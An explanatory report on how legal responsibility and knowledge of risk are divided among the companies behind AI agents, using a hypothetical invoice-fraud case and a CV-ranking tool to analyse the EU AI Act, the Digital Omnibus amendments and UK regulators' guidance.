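# Divided responsibility for AI agents among model providers, integrators and deployers

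## The companies behind an AI agent and what each can see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can read a mailbox, look up a record, fill in a form and send money, while a person checks its work only now and then. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that people already use agents widely to write software, run business activities and handle personal chores. An agentic workflow is a business process that one or more agents carry out, wholly or partly, together with their tools, data and any human approvals.

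Most agents work in a loop. Ordinary software, often called the wrapper, sends the goal and the latest information to a large language model, which usually runs on another company's computers. The model returns text, which is sometimes a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a database, opens a file or makes a payment. The wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to what the model has already received, and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent this way, as a coordinating wrapper around an outside model provider and a set of independent software services. The loop can therefore involve three or more companies before any business has put the agent to use.

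### Who stands behind an agent

The model provider trains the AI model and offers it to others. A cloud host rents out the computers on which the model, the wrapper or both run. The integrator builds the agent from a model, instructions, tools and safeguards. Tool providers supply the services, connectors and data sources that the agent calls while it runs. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. An affected party, such as a customer, a job applicant or a supplier waiting to be paid, bears the effects of the agent's actions without running it. The chain is all the companies whose products or decisions shape one workflow.

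These terms are not standard, and the differences cause confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the model provider the "developer", the integrator the "deployer", the deployer the "user" and the affected party the "recipient". Under the EU AI Act's definitions, the integrator is often the "provider" of the AI system.

One company can fill several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. Some cloud hosts also train models and distribute applications. A wholesaler that writes its own agent is both integrator and deployer. This removes one boundary where information can get lost, but the wholesaler still depends on others for the model and data.

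Outside researchers also struggle to see the full set of links. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, ran automated searches over public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The count falls to 4,520 when they exclude organisations that appear only rarely. Their map is densest around the big model providers and omits private deals. A contract between a small integrator and the data service its agent consults is seldom reported in the news, so the links that matter most in a particular workflow are probably the most likely to be missing.

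### A hypothetical case: six payments to the wrong account

Suppose a wholesaler buys an agent that pays its invoices. The integrator built the agent on a rented model. For each invoice, the agent checks the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account in a connected data service, and instructs the wholesaler's bank to pay. A member of staff must first approve any payment above €10,000.

A fraudster changes the account number in one supplier's entry in the data service. When six invoices from that supplier fall due, each for €8,000, the agent pays all €48,000 to the fraudster without sending any of the payments to a human for review. The wholesaler learns of the fraud when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

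The table lists what each party would ordinarily know, control and miss. Contracts and shared records can change any of these. For simplicity, the table leaves out the wholesaler's bank.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model behaved in its own tests; its known weaknesses | Training, updates and terms of access | The €10,000 limit; whether the bank details are true |
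| Cloud host | Computing use; whether the service is running | Servers and storage | What the agent's actions mean for the business |
| Integrator | The agent's instructions, tools and safeguards | The agent's design and, often, the record of its steps | How the model was trained; how the data service checks a change of account |
| Tool provider (the data service) | That the account number changed, when, and through which login | Its own checks and alerts | That an agent pays straight from its entries |
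| Deployer (the wholesaler) | Its orders, its suppliers and the payments that left its bank | The approval limit; the agent's access to the bank | The change of account; the model's weaknesses; the agent's steps, if the integrator holds the record |
| Affected party (the supplier) | Its true account number; that no money has come | Its own login to the data service | Almost everything else, perhaps even that an agent is involved |

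Combining what the three companies knew would have exposed the fraud after the first payment. The data service knew the account number had just changed, the supplier knew it had not made the change, and the wholesaler knew money was going to the new account.

The agent's instructions are divided in the same way. A model provider, an integrator and a deployer may each add standing text that steers the model, and *Position is Power* (2025), a study of such "system prompts", points out that each organisation can see only the text it added. The integrator might tell the agent to treat the data service as authoritative, while the wholesaler tells it to pay promptly and avoid needless queries. The model would act on both instructions together, but neither company would have read the other's.

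### Why nobody notices the risk

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business that uses an AI system may not know about risks that others in the chain have built into the system.

One problem is that knowledge stays inside the company that has it, probably for commercial confidentiality. The model provider may have found in testing that its model seldom questions data from a tool. If that finding stays in an internal file, the integrator designs its safeguards without it. The way models are sold doesn't force companies to share what they know, either. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a company can adapt an existing model without knowing how its makers built it, and the makers need not know how or why others adapt it.

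Another reason is that a company may not recognise a risk it has created. The data service might let a supplier change its account number after one email confirmation. That was tolerable when clerks looked up the entries and sometimes questioned them. It became dangerous when software began to pay from the entries automatically, and nothing prompted the service to notice the change. The problem is worse with AI, because the maker often cannot predict how its own product will behave in a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues give a small example. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, but a later one, with better models and oversight tools, did much better. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This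 is one anecdote, and models have improved since, but every model provider is in the same position when customers put its model to uses it has never tried.

Finally, a risk may come from how components work together. Each part of the invoice case is defensible on its own. A €10,000 limit is a sensible control on large mistakes. A directory that suppliers update themselves stays current. An agent that pays correct invoices on time does what the wholesaler bought it to do. Together, they let anyone who can alter one directory entry collect any number of payments below the limit. This is called an interaction risk, and testing each component alone does not reveal it. Experiments on combined systems provide some evidence of how common such risks are.

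The distinction matters in practice because disclosure only helps with secrecy. A law or contract requiring the model provider to share its test results would reveal the confidential finding. It would do little about the data service's confirmation email, which nobody there regards as a risk, and nothing about a combination that no company has examined. Reed and colleagues base their three reasons on legal analysis, not a count of incidents, so their paper does not show which causes the most harm in practice. In the invoice case, at least, the companies might still have missed the fraud even if they had shared every existing document.

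### A chain that changes while the agent runs

The companies involved in the case can change from one payment to the next. Reed and colleagues define agentic AI partly by its ability to call on information tools and recruit other AI systems as assistants while it works, and they warn that it may recruit untrustworthy ones. If the data service is down, an agent with web access might find the supplier's bank details somewhere else. An agent that delegates a batch of invoices to a specialised sub-agent brings in that sub-agent's integrator, and perhaps another model provider. The wholesaler's list of the companies behind the agent, though accurate when it signed the contract, would then be wrong for those payments.

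Chains of connected services could vary from run to run before there were AI agents. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note that this can happen because the result at one step can determine where the data goes next. Their example is a video system that detects a face, passes it to a separate recognition service, and then perhaps to a third system that raises an alert. The full set of companies involved may become clear only after the outcome. A programmer has usually written down the possible branches of such a system where someone can read them, whereas an agent's model picks the branch during the run.

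This matters most for general-purpose agents that have a browser and broad permissions. An integrator can reduce the problem by restricting an agent to a short list of approved tools, and should probably do so for an invoice agent. Cobbe and colleagues also note that relations between particular pairs of companies tend to persist even when the path between them varies.

### From many hands to the accountability horizon

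In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing what ethicists call the many-hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many parties contributed to an outcome. The visible cause of a mishap is often far removed from the important decision behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which she saw the problem arise. Companies write software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail or be incompatible with the code.

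Machine learning increased the number of people involved at every level. Cooper and colleagues follow a model through task framing, data selection, training, evaluation and monitoring. Different people work on each stage, and any of them may introduce a fault that grows later. Developers then build on ready-made models, so one component of the new system is already the work of many people.

Cobbe and colleagues moved the question of responsibility from people inside organisations to organisations connected by flows of data. They argue that typically no single actor has overall control of such a chain. They call the limit on what each participant can find out the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but may know nothing about the connections beyond. In the invoice case, the wholesaler knows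 its integrator and may know which model the agent uses, but it is unlikely to know which company hosts the data service or who checks the changes there.

A proper risk assessment needs knowledge of how the technology was made and of how a business uses it. Often no company has enough of both, which makes effective risk management, in their words, "difficult if not impossible". Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about tracing the harms that pre-trained models cause, which they call an addressable technical challenge. The two papers mostly cover different moments, before and after harm occurs. If every company had kept its records and handed them over, an investigator could reconstruct the six payments without much trouble. A risk assessment has to foresee the fraud, which is much harder to do from inside any one of those companies.

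Both papers predate the spread of agents and argue from concepts and examples, without measuring how much companies can actually see. Later work on agents is nonetheless consistent with their description. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in March 2026. They write that a single workflow may combine a model, coordinating software, a retrieval system, outside tools, user data and further services, all maintained by different parties. The person supervising the workflow may see only the final output, when the decisive event happened in an earlier tool call and another company holds the logs.

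### Gaps in knowledge, control and legal responsibility

Three gaps in responsibility can result from all this, and they can occur separately, though people often describe them as a single "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits the philosopher Andreas Matthias with coining the term in 2004. The argument for a single gap is roughly that neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do, and people are not responsible for what they can neither predict nor control, so nobody is responsible. This has some force as a claim about moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes it a condition of blame that a person could have influenced the event.

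A party has a knowledge gap when it lacks the information to recognise a risk, and a control gap when it cannot prevent or stop the harmful action. There is a gap in legal responsibility when the law gives nobody a duty to prevent the harm or to answer for it. Gardhouse and colleagues also distinguish responsibility, control and knowledge, and say that agents fragment all three.

In the invoice case, one company had the knowledge and another had the control. The data service knew that the account number had changed but could not stop a payment. The wholesaler could have cut off the agent's access to its bank at any time but saw no reason to. It might still legally owe the supplier, however little it knew. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the principle that a responsible party should have knowledge and control at the same time, and no company in the chain had both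 on the day of the first payment.

An organisation can sometimes be held legally responsible even when the test is not met. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it, even if it does not fully understand the model.

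Proposals for dividing responsibility also look different when gaps in control and gaps in knowledge are considered separately. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* holds that when a tool returns false results, the agent, meaning the wrapper, must reject them. In the invoice case, that would put the burden on the integrator's product. This is reasonable in terms of control, since the wrapper stands between the data service and the bank, but the duty is hard to meet because the false account number looked exactly like a true one. The integrator could have met it only by building in an independent check, such as holding payments to any recently changed account until somebody has telephoned the supplier.

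Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible but also consider the other companies according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. (Microsoft, a cloud host and model provider, funds the project behind their paper.) Jenkins and colleagues argue that the person who supervises an agent needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An accounts clerk at the wholesaler might have a button that halts the agent and a screen that lists its payments, but no authority to delay a supplier's payment on suspicion alone.

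Reed and colleagues point out that a regulator can later use the evidence from close monitoring against the company that did the monitoring, while a company that looks less closely can plausibly claim ignorance. They conclude that companies will prefer not to have knowledge that arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility. They offer no data on how often companies act this way, but the invoice case illustrates the incentive. An integrator that logs every change of bank details also creates evidence that it could have known about the change in this case.

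## Working out which legal duties fall on which company

A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role and on what the AI system is for, so staying ignorant of a risk does little to reduce them. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act places under its strictest rules because of their intended use. A company therefore needs to know both its role and the system's risk class to work out its duties. This is harder for agents than for most products because a business can give an agent a new purpose by typing a sentence, while the Act's roles come from product safety law, in which a manufacturer finishes a product, states its purpose and sells it.

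In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's 2024 AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed what one company in a supply chain must provide to another. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the combined text.

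### Finding a company's role

A company can find its position by answering four questions in order.

1. Does it train a general-purpose AI model, or have one trained, and offer it in the EU under its own name? If so, it is a model provider. An integrator that fine-tunes another company's model usually isn't one. Commission guidelines of July 2025 put the indicative threshold at a third of the computing power that went into training the original.
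2. Does it put an AI system on the market, or into service, under its own name? If so, it is that system's provider, as the integrator is in the invoice case. The definition also covers a company that has a system developed for it. A wholesaler that hires a contractor to write an agent, then runs it under its own name, is therefore the provider even though it wrote no code.
3. Does it use an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal purposes? If so, it is a deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is provider and deployer at once.
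4. Is the system high-risk? If not, few of the Act's duties apply to the system's provider or deployer.

Article 2 covers any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based, and any provider or deployer outside the EU whose system produces output for use inside it.

A system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. One covers products that EU safety law requires an independent body to check, such as lifts. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software that only makes a service more efficient, automates a task or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

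The other route, which matters more for business agents, is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider must document that assessment and register the system before selling it. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

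Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The Commission missed that deadline, so companies began the year classifying borderline systems from the legal text alone.

### What each role has to do

| Role under the Act | Usual company in an agent's chain | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
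| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Model provider | Documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of training content | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Integrator | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy and security; a conformity assessment before sale | From December 2027, or August 2028 for products |
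| Deployer of a high-risk system | Deployer | Following the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, informing the people affected | The same dates |
| Provider or deployer of any other system | Integrator or deployer | Supporting staff's understanding of AI; telling people in some cases that they are dealing with AI | Already, for the most part |

Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

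Article 53 contains the important duty for the rest of the chain. A model provider must give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the model's size and architecture, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, how it interacts with outside software, and the type and origin of its training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

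That minimum list does not include test results. The invoice agent's tendency to trust data from its tools is surely a limitation, so there is a good argument that the general duty covers it. But a model provider could supply every item in Annex XII without disclosing that tendency.

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must use it according to the instructions and assign its oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. For most systems on the Annex III list, the deployer must also tell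 people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Two of these duties cover only what the deployer controls. It must make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, and it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. This is fair to a deployer that rents an agent running on someone else's computers. The system's provider must likewise keep the logs it controls. If a tool provider holds the decisive record, however, neither logging duty covers it.

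Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union delayed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies that supervise and certify systems were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A system already on the market when the rules start generally comes under them only after a significant change to its design.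 Integrators update agents often, so many agents may not stay exempt for long.

### When a change makes a company the provider

Article 25(1) sets out three ways a deployer, distributor or any other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system after the original provider has sold it.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider of a high-risk AI system is to put its own name on it. For example, a recruitment agency that sells another firm's high-risk screening tool under its own brand becomes the tool's provider, although the two companies may allocate the obligations differently by contract.

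A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. An employer that replaces the model inside its screening tool with a cheaper one has probably made such a change, unless the original provider had planned for the replacement and assessed it.

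The third way matters most for agents. A company becomes the provider of a system that was not high-risk if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as office assistants that people can use for many tasks.

In all three situations the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The 2024 text required it to cooperate closely and to give the necessary information and reasonable technical access. Under the Omnibus's more specific wording, the original provider must now, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. These requirements are more useful than Annex XII's for finding hidden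 weaknesses. The original provider may still invoke trade secrets.

An original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. In the 2024 text, this exception referred only to handing over documentation, and the Omnibus wording adds cooperation. A cautious company can therefore remove the whole duty with one sentence in its terms. How many companies do so would need to be measured, but they have little to lose unless they want customers in recruitment, credit or education.

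Article 25(3) deals with physical products. If a lift manufacturer sells a lift under its own name with another firm's high-risk AI safety system inside, it is also the provider of that AI system.

During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament proposed extending the cooperation duties to model providers and penalising breaches. Only part of the extension survived. The duty to help a successor still binds only the original provider of an AI system, so a company that supplies only a model does not owe it. Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, now covers model suppliers. The 2024 Act set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the provider's duties in Article 16 and the deployer's in Article 26, but did not list Article 25. A builder would need to check the amended penalty article and national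 law to know whether an unhelpful supplier can be fined.

### A CV-ranking tool

Suppose a small software company takes a general-purpose agent platform that another firm sells for office work and instructs it to read job applications, compare them with the job advertisement and rank the candidates. The company then sells the resulting tool to employers under its own name.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk. The software company changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that made it high-risk, so the company is now its provider. It can't rely on the exemption for minor tasks, because that exemption excludes profiling, and ranking applicants from their personal data is almost certainly profiling. From December 2027, the company will have all the duties of a provider, and the employers that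 buy the tool will have those of a deployer, including telling applicants about it.

The software company will need help from the platform firm. For example, if the platform firm knows from its own tests that the platform tends to favour whichever application it reads first, it would have to disclose that failure mode. But if the platform's terms rule out high-risk uses, the software company has no right to such information, even though it is still the provider and has all of the duties. It may also be in breach of its contract. A builder should read those terms before it writes any code, since a company that cannot test the platform properly will struggle to complete an honest conformity assessment.

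If the software company rents a model directly and writes its own wrapper, it is the provider from the start under the ordinary definition. There is no earlier system and no original provider to help it, so it depends on the Article 53 documentation and whatever its written agreement with the model provider secures. A company building the same tool therefore has different rights to information depending on whether its supplier sold it a model or a system. The line between the two is not always clear, because model providers increasingly sell their models together with search, memory and ready-made tools.

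An employer could also skip the software company and paste two hundred CVs into its ordinary office assistant with a request to rank them. On a plain reading of the law, the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. Few small employers would expect that, and fewer could meet a provider's duties. In practice, this use would be unlawful for them, which may be what the legislators wanted.

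### The invoice agent

The agent that paid €48,000 to a fraudster probably falls outside the high-risk class. Annex III does not list paying companies' invoices, and its entry on creditworthiness concerns systems that assess people, which this agent does not do. The agent is also not a safety component of a regulated product.

The integrator is still the provider of an AI system and the wholesaler is still its deployer, but these roles bring few duties. Both must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which was previously to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. If the agent writes to suppliers, the integrator must design it so that the suppliers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The model provider must give the integrator its documentation. The Act doesn't require the integrator to run a risk management system,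 or the wholesaler to monitor the agent or keep its logs. Nor does it require anyone to examine how the approval limit, the supplier directory and the agent work together.

Legislators chose not to make payment agents a high-risk category under the EU AI Act. The high-risk requirements protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while a wholesaler's financial loss is mostly a matter for contract, payment and liability law. The Commission may add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed, so covering payment agents as a category would take new legislation. The Act therefore has no rules, beyond those on the model's documentation, for sharing information along the chain about many of the agents that businesses run in purchasing, bookkeeping or software maintenance.

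### An agent that drifts into a high-risk use

In both cases, somebody decided what the agent was for. Suppose instead that the wholesaler also uses the invoice agent to pay self-employed delivery drivers, and that the integrator's instructions tell the agent to hold any invoice likely to end in a dispute. After some months, the agent is holding the invoices of drivers who attract many customer complaints. A separate scheduling agent, which can read the notes the invoice agent keeps between runs, has begun to offer those drivers fewer routes. Although nobody at either company chose this, the two agents together now allocate work according to how individuals behave, which is one of the employment uses in Annex III.

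Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 25 makes a company the new provider when it modifies that purpose. On a literal reading, nobody has modified it here, because the documents still describe an invoice agent and a scheduling agent, so no high-risk duties apply. The drivers would then lack protection they would have had if the wholesaler had bought a system designed to rank them.

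One can also read the article as covering what companies do as well as what they write. On this reading, once the wholesaler knowingly lets the agents continue to allocate work, it is using them for that purpose and has changed their intended purpose. This is probably the better reading, since otherwise a company could use any system for anything as long as it did not change the paperwork. But the result is awkward, because the wholesaler becomes the provider of a system that it did not build and cannot document, and the integrator may have excluded high-risk uses and so owe it no help. In practice, the wholesaler would have to switch the function off.

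Even this reading does not cover the months before anyone noticed the drift, because the duties most likely to reveal it apply only to systems that already count as high-risk. The deployer's duty to monitor is one of these, so the wholesaler had no obligation under the Act to look. The integrator similarly had no obligation to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", because only the provider of a high-risk system has to do so. The Act defines that term to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, which fits the scheduling agent well.

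The integrator could be more exposed than it thinks, because sales material counts towards the intended purpose. If the integrator's website promised that the agent would "manage your contractors", a regulator could argue that the high-risk use was part of the intended purpose from the first sale. Broad marketing, which is common for agents, makes that argument easier.

The Commission has announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. These would be a good place to explain when continued use amounts to a change of purpose, although they would not bind courts. Companies can take some simple precautions whatever the guidelines say. An integrator can list the uses its agent is not intended for and withhold the tools and data those uses would need. A deployer can check what its agents actually do against Annex III every few months. In this example, blocking the scheduling agent's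 access to the payment notes would have been enough.

### Do tool providers escape?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt criticise the Act because the companies that supply agents' tools fall outside its main roles. Their reading is consistent with Article 3, which defines the "operators" with duties under the Act as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that runs a supplier directory, a payment connector or a search service is none of these, unless its service is an AI system. The data service in the invoice case would have no direct duty under the Act even if the agent were high-risk.

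The Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the whole system, including its tools, and there are reasonable arguments for this. A regulator has one company to pursue, and that company chose the tools and can replace them. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires also covers suppliers of tools and services, which gives the provider a way to obtain what it needs from them. Many tool providers cannot know that an agent is calling their tools, and it would be hard to justify imposing high-risk duties on the operator of every database on the internet because some agent might read it.

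These replies work well for an agent with a short, fixed list of tools, but are much weaker when the agent picks its tools while it runs. If the agent finds a service through a web search, the integrator did not choose that service and has no agreement with it. The Act also exempts free and open-source tools from the agreement, and requires no agreement outside the high-risk class. The criticism is therefore strongest for the open-ended agents it was written about. A narrower remedy than creating a new role for every tool provider would be to give duties only to providers that market their services for agents to use, since they at least know who their customers are.

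### The UK approach

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators apply existing law and consistently hold that an organisation using an agent remains responsible for what the agent does.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which Cooley (2026) dates to 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it. The CMA enforces consumer law, and breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

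Data protection law leads to a similar conclusion. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, responsibility for an agent's handling of personal data lies with the business that uses it and, "for the most part", not with the company that built it. The qualification matters because the law places duties on both controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A processor has some duties of its own, notably for security, and becomes a controller if it starts using the data for its own ends, as an integrator would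 by training its next product on a customer's records. The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November 2026, so its detailed expectations may change.

In financial services, a named individual may be accountable as well as the company. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when it uses agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the regulator is not relying on deployers alone. The FCA had earlier opened the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, to consider how AI may change retail financial services over the longer term and how regulation might need to adapt.

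The CMA, FCA, ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for an individual. It is therefore only indirect guidance for a company automating its accounts, as is their joint letter to ministers of 16 November, which sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

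An earlier paper, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), discusses business agents but carries a warning that it does not indicate the regulators' policy. According to ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks*, the DRCF paper concludes that the deploying organisation remains legally responsible however autonomous the agent is. But the DRCF paper also says, in a passage the law firm Wiggin quotes, that autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

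The UK approach has an advantage in the drift case. A regulator does not have to decide whether anyone modified an intended purpose, because the duties depend on what the organisation does with people's data. When the wholesaler's agents began using payment notes to decide which drivers got work, the wholesaler was using personal data for a new purpose, and it needed a lawful basis whether or not a manager had noticed. EU data protection law has the same rule, and the AI Act leaves it intact. A UK or EU company that finds its agent drifting should probably look at data protection law first.

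The approach does less for the wholesaler in the invoice case. Its suppliers are businesses, so consumer law mostly does not apply. Their bank details are personal data only if they are individuals, such as sole traders, and the wholesaler is not a financial firm. General law would still require the wholesaler to pay a supplier whose money went to a fraudster. But making the deployer responsible does not oblige the data service to report a changed account number, or the model provider to disclose that its model rarely flags such changes. The wholesaler would have to secure both by contract, from companies that may be much larger or that it has never dealt with.

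## Finding out what a workflow contains and getting information from suppliers

The wholesaler can't ask the data service for alerts, or the model provider for test results, until it knows that its agent depends on them. It therefore needs an inventory of the workflow that lists each part, where it comes from, what it can do, and which person keeps track of it.

### Drawing up an inventory

It makes sense to start with the actions that could do damage and work backwards from each. For a payment, that means listing the tool that sends it, the login the tool uses, the source of the account number, the instructions the model follows, and the model itself. Working from the integrator's contract would be quicker but would miss anything the contract doesn't mention, such as a free search tool or a password that an employee lent to the agent during a trial.

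Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a standard form for recording what an agent workflow contains. It has fields for the agent's owner and purpose, the model's version and where it runs, the instructions, each tool's source and permissions, the data and memory the agent can reach, and the agent's logins. It also covers the points where a person must approve an action, the emergency stop, any delegation to other agents, and the logs. A company can enter "unknown" in a field. Dutta and Moharir expect that suppliers would not fill in a form that demanded complete prompts or raw passwords.

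The table shows how the invoice agent's inventory might have looked before the fraud. Every owner listed works for the wholesaler, because someone there has to find out when a part changes, even if another company made the change.

| Part | Supplier | What it does or may do | Owner at the wholesaler | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with version number | Model provider, through the integrator | Chooses each step | IT manager | Its weaknesses; when the version will change |
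| Integrator's instructions | Integrator | Tell the agent to treat the supplier directory as authoritative | IT manager | The exact wording |
| Wholesaler's instructions | Wholesaler | Tell the agent to pay promptly and avoid needless queries | Accounts manager | Nothing |
| Purchase-order system | Wholesaler | Read only | Purchasing manager | Nothing |
| Supplier directory | Data service | Read only; supplies the account number for every payment | Accounts manager | How the service checks a change of account |
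| Bank connection | Wholesaler's bank | Sends payments; a person approves those above €10,000 | Finance director | Whether the bank compares the payee's name with the account |
| Logins for the directory and the bank | Data service; bank | The bank login can pay from one account only | IT manager | Who at the integrator can use them |
| Sub-agents | None | The agent may not delegate | IT manager | Nothing |
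| Record of the agent's steps | Integrator | Shows each tool call | IT manager | How long the integrator keeps it |

The last column is in effect a list of questions for suppliers. The wholesaler should probably start with the data service, because every payment depends on the directory.

An inventory also needs to record how the parts connect. A reader could work out from the table, but not from a list of names and version numbers, that an edit to the directory can redirect payments nobody approves.

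Automated tools are not yet much help in finding connections. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares three existing programs that scan an agent's code and generate an inventory. Two recovered no explicit connections, though one of them identified some of the agents' own parts. The third, Cisco's, found 141 components and 22 relationships, mostly between an agent and its model. A list like that would not show an account number passing from a directory to a bank. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival tool, so it may be slightly unfair to the three programs.

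Keeping the inventory current is harder than writing it. Jenkins and colleagues note that documentation for ordinary software also falls out of date, and that practitioners often complain of missing, obsolete or ambiguous documents. Jenkins and colleagues would also like to record what each company in a workflow controls and when a duty to monitor or intervene passes to someone else. This record would be valuable for the invoice agent, but the companies would mostly have to negotiate what goes in it, and no scanning tool could fill it in.

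### Bills of materials, and what they miss

Software companies already exchange inventories called software bills of materials (SBOMs). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. An SBOM gives each component's name, version, producer and dependencies, and each component may have components of its own. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used piece of code, a company can search its SBOMs to see whether it is affected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

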